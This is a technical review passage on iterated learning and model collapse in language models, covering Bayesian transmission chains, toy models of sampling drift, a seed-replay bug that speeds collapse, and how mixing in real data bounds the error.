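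Reali and Griffiths showed in *Words as alleles* (2010) that Bayesian learners who pass on the frequencies of competing words are mathematically equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift. A simple case makes the connection visible. A learner hears a word x times out of N, and has a prior worth α extra hearings, split evenly between the word and its rival. The learner's estimate of the word's share is

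(x + α/2) / (N + α)

so on average the distance from an even split shrinks by the factor N/(N + α) in each generation. With α = 0 the learner just copies the observed share, which is drift without any pull. With α = 1 the factor is 0.91 for ten hearings and 0.999 for a thousand, which gives half-lives of about 7 and 700 generations. A real attractor can therefore be undetectable when each generation passes on plenty of data.

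According to *Words as alleles*, this neutral model, in which no word has an advantage, also reproduces the S-shaped curve that new forms typically follow as they spread through a language. A form's steady rise in one chain is therefore weak evidence that something favours it.

### Reading a language model's prior from its chains

If chains end at the learner's prior, an experimenter can run them to discover it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with GPT-4, without changing its weights, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new current age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again, with no record of the previous answer. For each task, they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1.

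The chains for lifespans settled after about 2 rounds and those for cake baking times after 3. The chains for film earnings settled after 11, which left only one round to confirm that they had. Several of the resulting distributions looked like those psychologists had obtained from people, although for some tasks Zhu and Griffiths could only compare them by eye with published graphs of the human results.

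They also tested whether a recovered prior could predict new answers. GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein switched a gene on or off, on a scale from 0 to 1. For proteins that switch genes on, a Bayesian model with the recovered prior had a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a model with a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the errors were 0.27 and 0.26. The recovered prior did better on correlation in both cases, but judging by these errors, it improved little on the uniform prior.

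In a third task, GPT-4 saw the outcome of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. A program then simulated ten flips with the predicted bias, and GPT-4 saw those in the next round. Most chains moved towards all heads or all tails. If this reflects GPT-4's prior, that prior puts most of its weight on coins that almost always land on the same side.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a simpler explanation. If the model always predicts 70 heads in a hundred after seeing seven in ten, the only randomness comes from the virtual coins, because the model isn't sampling from a posterior. The chain then behaves like the ten gene copies in the genetic drift example and ends by chance at all heads or all tails. Cui and Yu call such an endpoint a "false prior".

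Their test is to vary the start. A chain that samples from a posterior forgets it, while a copying chain that starts with three heads in ten ends in all heads 30 percent of the time. They tried six models from 2024, again at temperature 1:

- GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like the copying chain.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended around one half from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B ended at low shares of heads.
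- GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could never get stuck at the other end. Gemma 2 2B avoided predicting all heads and showed the opposite pattern.

On the lifespan task, the outputs of all six models stopped depending on the starting point. The same model can therefore sample in one task and respond almost deterministically in another, and setting the temperature to 1 doesn't guarantee that it samples from a posterior.

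GPT-4 was not among the six, so its coin result could still reflect a real prior. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains at 30, 50 and 70 percent heads. Copying chains from those starts, when pooled, would pile up symmetrically at both ends, as would chains driven by a real prior for one-sided coins. Sorting the chains by starting value would distinguish copying from a real prior.

In Cui and Yu's test, if the endpoint still depends on the start after the chains have run long enough, the model is not sampling from a posterior in the way the proof requires. If the endpoint doesn't depend on the start, it may still differ from the prior. For example, with an 80 percent reliable sign, the pick-the-likeliest learners end up spending half their time in A wherever they start, although A's prior is 0.7. The endpoints of GPT-4o's chains didn't depend on the start either, and Cui and Yu don't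 conclude that the model's prior favors coins that always land heads.

### Language models that learn invented languages

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, ran simulations close to Kirby's with Meta's Llama 3 70B. The meanings were 27 groups of one to three shapes in three colours, and the first generation received random words such as "watopo". Pairs of agents running the same model saw 15 words in their prompt, used them in a guessing game and then named all 27 groups. Part of the resulting vocabulary went to the next generation. There were six chains of eight generations.

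The languages quickly became easier for the model to reproduce, as happens with human learners. But the words also grew longer, and more of them came to have several meanings. The number of different words per meaning fell from 0.71 to 0.52. Structure, measured by whether similar meanings had similar words, did not increase significantly, even though the experimenters always passed on the more structured of the two agents' vocabularies.

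These chains converged on output that suited the model, which is roughly what the theory predicts. They aren't a clean test of the theory, because the agents always chose the most likely next token, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect contributed to the ambiguity. Using a word twice makes an agent more likely to use it again.

A similar theory applies to retraining chains. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ren and others that if a language model's learning from its prompt approximates Bayesian inference, repeated training on its own output strengthens its prior biases in every round. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently the sentence structures in generated text matched their meanings over ten generations of retraining. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Convergence to a prior determines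 only where a chain ends up, so a trend in one measure can reverse before then.

### When learners differ or new data come in

The proof assumes that every learner has the same prior. Griffiths and Kalish define a prior broadly, as everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis. For a language model, this includes its original training, its fine-tuning and the wording of its instruction. All of these stay constant in a transmission chain with one model and one instruction, and in a retraining chain that restarts from the same base model. Guo and colleagues chose the restarting design for this reason. Under continued training, the prior changes with the weights, so the attractor can change as the chain proceeds.

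Mixing learners has a milder effect. Suppose learners with priors of 0.7 and 0.3 for A take turns, and each passes on one sign that is 80 percent reliable. In the long run, the first kind hold A 60 percent of the time and the second kind 40 percent. Both groups move away from their own priors, so a chain that alternates between two companies' models may not end up where either model would alone.

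The proof also assumes a closed loop, in which each learner sees only its predecessor's output. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) says the theory predicts that what such a chain retains moves towards the learners' expectations and away from the evidence. A steady supply of outside data changes the endpoint, although the same data given only to the first learner would eventually have no effect. In the two-hypothesis example, suppose B is true and each learner also receives one sign from the world, as reliable as the predecessor's 80 percent sign. Sampling learners then hold A 50 percent of the time instead of 70 percent. With ten signs from the world in each generation, they hold it 3 percent of the time.

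## Model collapse: how sampling error accumulates

Repeated retraining changes text even when each model reproduces exactly the word frequencies in its training data. Each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's output, and the word frequencies in that sample vary by chance, as gene frequencies do in genetic drift. This *sampling error* is the best-understood cause of model collapse.

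Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails (rare cases) of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has much less variance. Two toy models show how sampling error alone can lead from early to late collapse.

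### Words that drop out

Suppose a model is just a table of word frequencies. To train it, count the words in a text of n words and give each word a probability equal to its share. To generate the next text, draw n words from the table. A word with a probability of 0.001 is missing from a text of 1,000 words with probability

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In 37 percent of cases the word does not occur, so its share in the next table is zero and no later text can contain it. In the other 63 percent it occurs 1.58 times on average, so its average share rises. These gains exactly balance the losses, which keeps the word's expected share at 0.001 in every generation.

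This is the Wright–Fisher process with words in place of gene copies. Every chain therefore ends with a single word repeated n times, and each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original text. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this outcome *total collapse* in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*

As with the gene copies, diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/n on average each generation, so it halves about every 0.69n generations. Seddik and colleagues prove that the expected time to total collapse is at least of order n and at most of order n². Their simulations suggest it is close to n.

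Many words disappear long before that. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long a word survives from the number of times λ that it occurs in the original text. In a long text, its chance of still being there after k generations is about

1 − exp(−λgₖ)

where g₁ = 1 and each later g is 1 − exp(−g) of the one before. The value of gₖ always lies between 1/k and 3/k.

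| Occurrences in the original text | Chance of surviving 10 generations | Chance of surviving 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 percent | 2 percent |
| 10 | 82 percent | 18 percent |
| 100 | nearly 100 percent | 86 percent |

A word that is ten times as frequent as another lasts roughly ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues also retrained simple models that predict each word from the few before it, starting from Wikipedia text and generating a million words each time. The number of surviving words stayed close to what their formulas predict.

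Language models learn a separate set of next-word probabilities for each context. Seddik and colleagues point out that n is then the number of examples of one context. This number may be small even in a huge text, so the probabilities for that context can collapse fairly quickly. A neural network softens this effect because it also learns from similar contexts and never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Seddik and colleagues tested a small GPT-2-style network that generates Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. When each generation trained only on the previous one's output, the next-character probabilities moved further from the first generation's over time.

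### A bell curve that narrows

In the other toy model, the data are numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Training estimates the mean and variance from n numbers, and generation draws n new numbers from the estimated curve.

The standard method, *maximum likelihood*, picks the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Since any sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, this estimate is slightly too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t generations the expected variance is therefore

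E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ₀²

With n = 100, about 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 generations and 0.7 percent after 500.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance of every chain still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. For example, a rise of 20 percent followed by a fall of 20 percent leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the variance. After many generations, most chains have shrunk, but a few have grown so much that they keep the average constant.

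Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated this with 10,000 chains that started from a variance of 1, drew 100 numbers per generation and used an unbiased estimate of the variance. The variance was below 0.05 in about 10 percent of the chains after 100 generations and in over 70 percent after 500. By then, however, the largest variance in any chain exceeded 10,000, and the average squared error was above 12,000.

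Meanwhile the fitted mean takes a random step in each generation, with a variance of σₜ²/n. The steps get smaller as the curve narrows, so the walk slows down and stops. With maximum likelihood, the expected squared steps add up to

(σ₀²/n) × [1 + (1 − 1/n) + (1 − 1/n)² + …] = σ₀²

which doesn't depend on n. The mean comes to rest about one original standard deviation from where it began, in the root-mean-square sense, whether each generation draws a hundred numbers or a million. Larger samples only delay the outcome. Across many chains, the resting places have the same mean and variance as the original data, as if each chain had picked one of the original numbers at random and kept it.

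Suresh and colleagues show 25 such chains with n = 100. The standard deviation falls towards zero in every chain, and the means settle at different values. They also prove that the time this collapse takes grows at most in proportion to n.

### Three sources of error

Sampling error is one of three sources of model collapse that Shumailov and colleagues name. They call it *statistical approximation error*, and it would vanish if the samples were infinitely large.

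*Functional expressivity error* arises when the model can't represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps will be wrong however much data there is. Without other sources of error, this error occurs only once, because the next generation's data come from a single bell curve, which another single bell curve can fit perfectly.

*Functional approximation error* comes from the training procedure, for example when the method that adjusts the weights favours some solutions over others. It would remain even with unlimited data and unlimited model capacity. Both toy models leave it out, although it could push every generation in the same direction.

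In *The Curse of Recursion*, an earlier version of the work, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) listed only two sources of error, finite samples and limited models. They stated that without sampling error nothing would change after the first generation. That is true for those two sources, but an imperfect training procedure could keep changing the model even with infinite samples. In the 2024 version, they still call sampling error the primary source, but the toy models can't confirm this because they contain no training error to compare it with.

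### The experiments that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which had 125 million weights and was small even at the time. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on the task from 115 to 34. Then they cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations became the training set for the next generation. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

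When the training sets contained no original articles, the models learned part of the task but lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When a tenth of the original data was kept, the loss was minor. The sample texts deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the original model continued with text about Revival architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

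To test whether such repetition caused the decline, the experimenters penalised repeated words during generation. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original. They also used the first model to score the later generations' texts. A growing share of these texts were likely under the first model, but a growing number were texts it would almost never have produced.

The experiment is weak evidence about sampling error because the models generated their continuations with *beam search* rather than random sampling. The models kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step and output the best one at the end. This favours common wordings in every generation, whatever the sample size, much like the learners that always pick the most likely hypothesis. However, the prompts always came from the original articles, which anchored the chain even when the training set contained none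 of them. *The Curse of Recursion* reports only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned language models.

Image models changed faster. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained generators of faces and of handwritten digits from scratch on images from earlier generators. Quality and diversity declined within five generations. When the generators instead produced more typical images, quality held up but diversity fell even faster.

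### How fast samples must grow

Xu and colleagues describe recursive training as a random walk of the model's parameters. The sample size determines how long the steps are, and the estimation method determines whether they tend to go in one direction.

Their simplest example is a bell curve whose variance is fixed at 1, so that each generation only has to estimate the mean. The errors of successive generations are independent and their variances add up. If generation T's estimate is θ_T, and nₜ is the size of the sample drawn at step t, then

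Var(θ_T) = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ + … + 1/n_{T−1}

With 100 numbers per generation, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 after 100 generations and 3.2 after 1,000. The estimate never stops drifting, because the curve can't narrow in this case.

Larger samples can keep the walk's variance bounded if they grow fast enough. Xu and colleagues prove, for a broad class of unbiased estimators, that growth in proportion to t¹⁺ˢ is enough for any s above zero. Growth in proportion to t is just too slow, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the sample size starts at n and then grows as nt², for example, the variance never exceeds 2.65/n, but the thousandth generation needs about a million times as many samples as the first.

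Since the steps have no preferred direction, some chains improve by luck. With a constant sample size, the formula of Xu and colleagues implies that the second generation's estimate of the mean is closer to the truth than the first generation's in 35 percent of chains. The tenth generation's estimate is closer than the first's in 19 percent. These percentages are the same for any constant sample size, and no schedule of sample sizes can raise them above 50 percent.

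Bias makes collapse harder to prevent because errors in the same direction add up in proportion to the number of generations, t, rather than √t. If the bias shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, then n has to grow faster than t². If the bias doesn't shrink at all, no increase in sample size prevents collapse. Xu and colleagues compare two estimators that both have a mean squared error of 0.01 in a single step. One averages 100 numbers, and the other averages 200 and then adds a constant 0.07. After 100 generations, the first is typically off by about 1 and the second by about 7.

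This may be the theory's most important result for language models. Beam search, a low temperature or a quality filter favours the same kinds of text no matter how much text a model generates, so larger samples would not remove the bias.

In the networks of models analysed in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), errors accumulate when generated data pass through a closed loop. A model in these networks can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources.

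### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Whether these results count as collapse depends on the definition. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some papers used more than one without saying so. Several of the definitions concern the *population risk*, a model's average error on real data. The table applies all eight to two of Shumailov and colleagues' results: the bell-curve chain with corrected variance estimates and the OPT-125m chain without original articles.

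| What counts as collapse | Bell-curve chain | OPT-125m chain |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise in average error | yes | yes |
| A catastrophic rise in average error | yes, eventually | depends on the threshold |
| Average error that grows without limit | yes | no |
| Variance that goes to zero | yes | not shown |
| Loss of rare real cases | yes | disputed |
| Loss or merging of separate clusters in the data | not applicable (one cluster) | no |
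| Output that real data would never contain | no (a bell curve rules out no number) | yes |
| A change in how much additional data helps | not tested | not tested |

Schaeffer and colleagues read the perplexity curves of OPT-125m as rising at first and then falling back to a plateau 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level, so the error doesn't grow without limit. They also conclude that the model didn't lose rare cases, because later generations tended to produce text to which the first model assigned high probability. This is their least convincing conclusion, because successive models losing rare cases would show the same shift towards likely text.

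Shumailov and colleagues define collapse by lost tails and merged clusters. They also prove that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. That growth comes from random drift in the mean, not from lost tails or merged clusters, so the distance should not be read as a measure of lost diversity.

Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they define collapse differently. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real images in the training set, and the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who reserve the word for errors that grow without limit, cited the graph as evidence that keeping the real data avoids collapse.

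Researchers also disagree about whether to average over chains at all. Xu and colleagues argue that a developer trains one chain and needs to know what will probably happen to that one, not the average of thousands. *Context Collapse* (2026) likewise prefers statements that hold for almost every chain. The simulation with 10,000 chains supports this view, because its average error is a poor guide to a typical run. The question is still unsettled, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that collapse still lacks a general definition.

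### Which threats are realistic

Most of the alarming results come from chains that discard all earlier data after every generation. Schaeffer and colleagues object that, in practice, generated text is added to the existing human text. In the cases that researchers have analysed, the average error stays bounded when data accumulates this way. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore don't expect the average error of future large models to rise catastrophically. They do expect models to lose rare data and some of the variety in human text, but they can't say how much or how fast.

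This forecast covers *pretraining*, the initial training on web-scale text, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that other settings may differ. A developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own answers decides whether to keep the old data, so a closed loop is quite possible in that setting.

Average error may also be a poor early warning of collapse. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which the models' next-token probabilities became concentrated on fewer options well before standard performance measures got worse. This fits the toy models, where the common words that dominate an average disappear last.

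Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that collapse would take far too long to matter. In the word-table model, they estimate that the expected time to total collapse is proportional to the size of the data times its *entropy*, a measure of how varied the data are. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing even the onset of collapse.

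The argument works for total collapse but not for its onset. In the same toy model, a word that occurs once has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first generation, however long the text is. A quadrillion is also the wrong number for a rare context, which may occur only a few dozen times. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves count the loss of rare data among the real threats, so their estimate is best read as applying only to the last stage.

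### Where pure sampling error leads

When sampling error is the only cause of change, diversity tends toward zero, while content follows a random walk that stops wherever it is when no diversity remains.

Suppose 20 percent of the texts in a retraining chain express a certain opinion, and each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Eventually either all the texts will express the opinion or none will, and the probability that all will is 20 percent. If the models had a prior that favoured one side, the outcome would also depend on that prior.

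Sampling error accumulates slowly when samples are of realistic size. Liu and Han trained each generation on 2,100 texts. At that size, sampling error removes about 1 percent of the diversity over twenty generations. If half the texts have a trait, that share would typically move by about two percentage points over five generations. If the share of texts with a common trait changes by much more than that within a few generations, a bias in the training, the sampling or the filter is more likely the cause. Such a bias can push every chain in the same direction.

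## How fast and in which direction retrained language models move

Some chains in Liu and Han's experiments lost most of their diversity in three generations, far faster than sampling error alone could explain. This happened because the way the software drew random numbers turned ordinary noise into consistent movement in one direction.

### The same random numbers in every generation

A computer calculates random numbers from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Researchers often fix the seed so others can reproduce their results. Liu and Han used seed 42 for every text in every generation of a chain of StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model. The share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When each text had its own seed, the share stayed above 0.99.

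The feedback works like this:

1. The program vLLM, which many researchers use to run language models, picks each token by a lottery. It draws a random number q for every token in the vocabulary and writes the token with the largest p/q, where p is the token's probability. A token with a low q therefore has an advantage. Over many independent draws, each token still wins exactly as often as its probability implies.
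2. With a shared seed, every text gets the same values of q at the same position. At one position, "in" had an extremely low q, and 262 of 800 unrelated texts had "in" there. About 5 would have been normal.
3. Fine-tuning on these texts raises the probability of the tokens that won.
4. In the next generation the same seed gives the same values of q. The favoured tokens now have a higher p as well as a low q, so they win in even more texts.

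The phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts from the base model, then in 16, then in 577 and finally in all 800. Nothing in the prompts suggested it.

Liu and Han describe the process with a simplified formula. Suppose a token has probability p in every text and its random number is x. It then wins in a share of the texts equal to

w(p) = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

If x is redrawn for each generation, w(p) equals p on average, so the token's probability wanders without a consistent direction. It keeps moving in one direction if x stays the same. For example, if p starts at 0.05, x is fixed at 0.05, and each round of fine-tuning closes half the gap between p and w(p), the token's probability rises from 5 percent to 22, 53 and then 74 percent over three generations. In this model, the probability ends at either 0 or 1, depending on x and the starting probability.

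Liu and Han tested sharing and replay separately on two models:

| Seed | Same for all texts | Same in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B after 3 generations | StableLM-3B after 3 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed throughout | yes | yes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| New shared seed per generation | yes | no | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| One permanent seed per text | no | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New seed for every text | no | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |

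The fast loss occurs only when both conditions hold. Using a new shared seed in each generation mostly prevents it, but the same phrase can still become more common by chance in more than one generation. Liu and Han followed three such chains to the eighth generation, and a phrase spread to 15 percent of the texts in one chain and 30 percent in another.

Changing the seeds afterwards did not fully undo the collapse. When the third-generation model from the collapsed chain generated new texts with separate seeds, the share of unique sequences recovered to 0.82. The phrase that had filled every text still appeared in 46 percent of the new ones, so retraining had changed the model's weights to favor it.

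At temperature 0.7, variety declined slowly whether or not the seed was replayed. With separate seeds, StableLM-2-1.6B's variety fell from 0.99 to 0.92 in six generations, whereas at temperature 1 it had shown no measurable loss in five. A low temperature removes rare wordings in every generation, so this slower decline also has a consistent direction.

### What this means for reports of fast collapse

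Liu and Han say that any loss of variety within a few generations could come from a reused random seed. They suggest checking whether a whole batch of texts shared one seed, whether the seed changed between generations, and whether texts from different prompts start with the same words unusually often.

Liu and Han found the pattern in one published study, a 2025 paper by Kazdan and colleagues that used Google's Gemma-2-27B. The study's program sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time under a single seed. In one of the released data sets, three quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. The duplicates went into the next round of training, but Liu and Han could not tell how much this affected the study's results.

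They did not check other reports, such as a 2023 paper by Briesch and colleagues in which the outputs shrank to a few distinct strings. A replayed seed is unlikely to explain the results from the OPT-125m chains of Shumailov and colleagues, because those chains used beam search, which doesn't pick tokens at random.

With separate seeds, five of Liu and Han's eight models drifted slowly. Their texts became longer and harder for an outside model to predict, with increases in perplexity over three generations ranging from a third to about a doubling. Liu and Han consider this consistent with gradually accumulating errors. But in their five-generation chain of StableLM-2-1.6B, perplexity went from 94 to 116, 132, 145, 149 and 147, which looks more like levelling off than drifting at a constant rate.

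The other three models became incoherent within three generations. IBM's Granite-3.3-2B wrote word salad in the second generation, and in the third, 93 percent of its texts contained long runs of symbols. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models broke down more slowly, into lists of words and sudden changes of language. At least 98 percent of each model's sequences were still unique. Granite's perplexity fell from 669 to 319 in the last generation, probably because rows of brackets are easier to predict than word salad. Liu and Han didn't test whether their prompts or training settings caused the breakdown. Without a replayed seed, slow drift is common but not guaranteed.

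### Eight models on one route

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, found that retrained models repeatedly moved in the same direction, whereas different runs of a random walk should go in different directions. They used eight open models with 1 to 3 billion weights from six organisations. In each generation, all eight continued short openings of human texts, and a program mixed the results into a pool of 2,100 texts. Liu and Han then fine-tuned each model on the whole pool, always restarting from its base weights. Every text had its own seed.

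The models gradually stopped using *function words* (here, the twenty most frequent small words of English, such as "the", "of" and "and"). The other words they used became longer, and late in a text the models often produced chains of loosely related words. One fifth-generation text contains "grateful thankful held adopted possessed required needed necessary". None of the models began repeating whole phrases.

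| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words per 1,000 words | 211 | 154 | 115 | 95 | 83 | 78 | 74 |
| How far above the final 74 | 137 | 80 | 41 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Average embedding distance from the start | 0 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.098 |

Liu and Han compared the direction in which each model moved in embedding space with the average direction of the other seven. The cosine between the two was 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This agreement could still be due to chance, because models that share a pool also share its random quirks. A second run with different random numbers is stronger evidence, because each model moved in almost exactly the same direction as before (cosine 0.993).

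By the tenth generation, the use of function words had almost stopped falling. The second row of the table suggests that the distance from 74 roughly halves in each generation, which means s ≈ 0.5 and a half-life of one generation in the earlier equation. The chain was therefore approaching a stable value from the beginning, although the first three generations alone could be mistaken for directed drift.

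That level would be an attractor only if chains that started below it, with fewer than 74 function words per thousand, rose to it. Liu and Han didn't run any such chains, and they ran only one chain to the tenth generation. The restarts may also matter, since with continued training the models might settle at a different level or keep changing.

The direction of the drift came largely from a setting in the generating program. To avoid repetition, Liu and Han lowered the score of any token that a text had already used, and lowered it further with each use. This penalty affected function words most in every generation because texts repeat them most. Without the penalty, function words became more common instead of rarer, rising from 302 per thousand in the base models' texts to 339 over four generations. The models also began to repeat themselves, until the quality filter rejected about half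 of their texts.

### Delay and departure

A few companies' models write much of the machine-generated text on the web, so later models might all come to write like the largest supplier's model. To test this, Liu and Han had Microsoft's Phi-2 write 28, 50 or 90 percent of the training pool. They chose Phi-2 because its text differed most from the other models' text, so any shift toward it should have been easy to see.

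Liu and Han split the effect into two parts. They traced each model's path through embedding space in the run with equal shares, and found the point on that path nearest to the same model in another run. The *delay* is how far back along the path this point lies, and the *departure* is the model's distance from the path. A model that follows the same path more slowly has a delay but no departure. Two equal-share runs also differ slightly, almost entirely in departure, so they subtracted that difference.

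| Who wrote the pool | Generations behind equal shares after five generations | Delay as a percentage of delay plus departure |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 50 percent | 0.8 and 1.3 | 54 and 57 |
| Phi-2, 90 percent | 2.7 and 2.5 | 72 and 64 |
| SmolLM2, 50 percent | 0.1 and 0.5 | 6 and 11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 50 percent | slightly ahead in both runs | not calculated |
| Humans, 25 percent | 1.5 | 96 |
| Humans, 50 percent | 2.4 | 98 |

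Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs. No share of Phi-2 brought the other models closer to its text than equal shares did, and at 90 percent they ended farther away than with equal shares. The departures leaned towards Phi-2, but they leaned towards it more than towards every other model only at 90 percent, and a second method of computing embeddings didn't confirm that result.

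Phi-2 seems to have slowed the other models by moving slowly itself. When it wrote 90 percent of the pool, it drifted less than half as far as it did when the models contributed equally. It therefore kept supplying text from an early part of the route, which held the others back. When Qwen3-1.7B was the main supplier, it kept its usual pace and the group didn't slow down. This explanation rests on only three suppliers, all small models.

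Adding human text to the pool also slowed the models. Phi-2 still wrote half of the machine-generated text in these runs, so the fairest comparison is with the run in which it wrote half of the whole pool. Compared with that run, the models were 0.7 generations behind when a quarter of the pool was human text and 1.7 generations behind when half was, though they stayed close to the route.

Human text may have reduced how far the models would eventually move, as well as how fast. When half the pool was human text, the rate of function words fell from 211 to 166, 142, 129, 122 and 119. Each drop was about half the previous one, which suggests that the rate would level off near 116, well above 74. The embedding distance was still growing in the fifth generation, so only a longer run could settle this, but simple models of anchored retraining do predict a different end point.

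### Replacing old data or keeping it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the old data, including the original human data, and added each generation's output to it. The error stayed bounded.

Linear regression shows why. Suppose a quantity y depends on d inputs, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient, and the measurements of y contain noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the coefficients from T real examples. For inputs that follow a standard normal distribution, its average squared prediction error, apart from the noise itself, is

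V = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Each later model learns from T examples whose y values come from the previous model, with new noise added. If these examples replace the old ones, the independent errors add up, and their expected total after n generations is nV.

Now let the data accumulate, and for simplicity use the same inputs in every generation. The fit to all the data is then the average of the fits to the n batches. The old batches average out at the previous estimate, ŵₙ₋₁, and the new batch gives ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ, where eₙ is its error. The new estimate is therefore

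ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

and the expected error is

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds π²/6 × V, or about 1.65V. After a hundred generations, replacing gives 100V and accumulating 1.63V.

Accumulation limits the error, but nothing in the formula for ŵₙ pulls the estimate back towards the true value. The estimate follows a random walk whose steps get shorter and shorter, and it settles at a value determined by chance.

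Accumulating data also works less well against bias. Suppose a low temperature or a filter shifts every generated batch by the same amount b. With accumulation, generation n adds a shift of only b/n, but the total, b(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), still grows without limit, though very slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues always generated their data by random sampling, and they leave deterministic generation and filtering by humans to later work.

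Keeping all earlier data makes the training set larger in every generation. Kazdan and colleagues instead trained each generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Liu and Han describe the result as a slow and gradual degradation.

### A fixed share of real data

Including a fixed share of real data in each generation's training set pulls the chain toward that data. Suppose each new estimate is a weighted average, with weight w on the estimate from real data and 1 − w on the estimate from the previous model's output. Each generation then multiplies the chain's distance from the real data by 1 − w, which is attraction with s = 1 − w. At w = 0.1, the distance has a half-life of 6.6 generations.

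When every generation reuses the original real data, the chain's attractor is whatever that data set implies, including its chance errors. Collecting new real data in each generation makes the attractor the truth instead. The table applies the regression example to both cases, with equal weights for real and generated data.

| Training data in each generation | Squared error from noise after 100 generations | Shift caused by a bias b after 100 generations |
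|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 100V | 99b |
| All data so far | 1.6V | 4.2b |
| Original real data and latest output | 1.3V | b |
| New real data and latest output | 0.7V | b |

If each round of retraining on the model's own outputs adds a shift of b, giving real data a weight of w in every round makes the total shift level off at b(1 − w)/w. With a tenth of the weight on real data, the chain would settle 9b away from the truth.

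The conditions for avoiding collapse are less clear-cut for language models and other generators. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025), Bertrand and colleagues showed in 2024 that a chain that always retains the original data avoids collapse if the proportion of generated data is small.

He and colleagues analyse the case with new real data in every generation. They have in mind companies that must delete users' data after a time, for example under California's privacy law. If k is the number of real examples divided by the number of generated ones, the best constant weight on the real data is

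w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the best weight on the real data, w*, is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. This weight makes the squared error 38 percent lower than using the latest real data alone. The generated data can help because they carry information from earlier real data that the company no longer has.

Simply pooling real and generated data is never optimal. With equal numbers of each, pooling raises the error only slightly. With ten generated examples for every real one, it gives the real data a weight of 0.09 when the best weight is 0.27, and the squared error is almost twice what it would be at the best weight. To use the best weight, a developer has to know which texts are real, and on the web that is often unclear. According to Liu and Han, an industry study found some AI-generated text in 74 percent of 900,000 new English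 web pages from April 2025.

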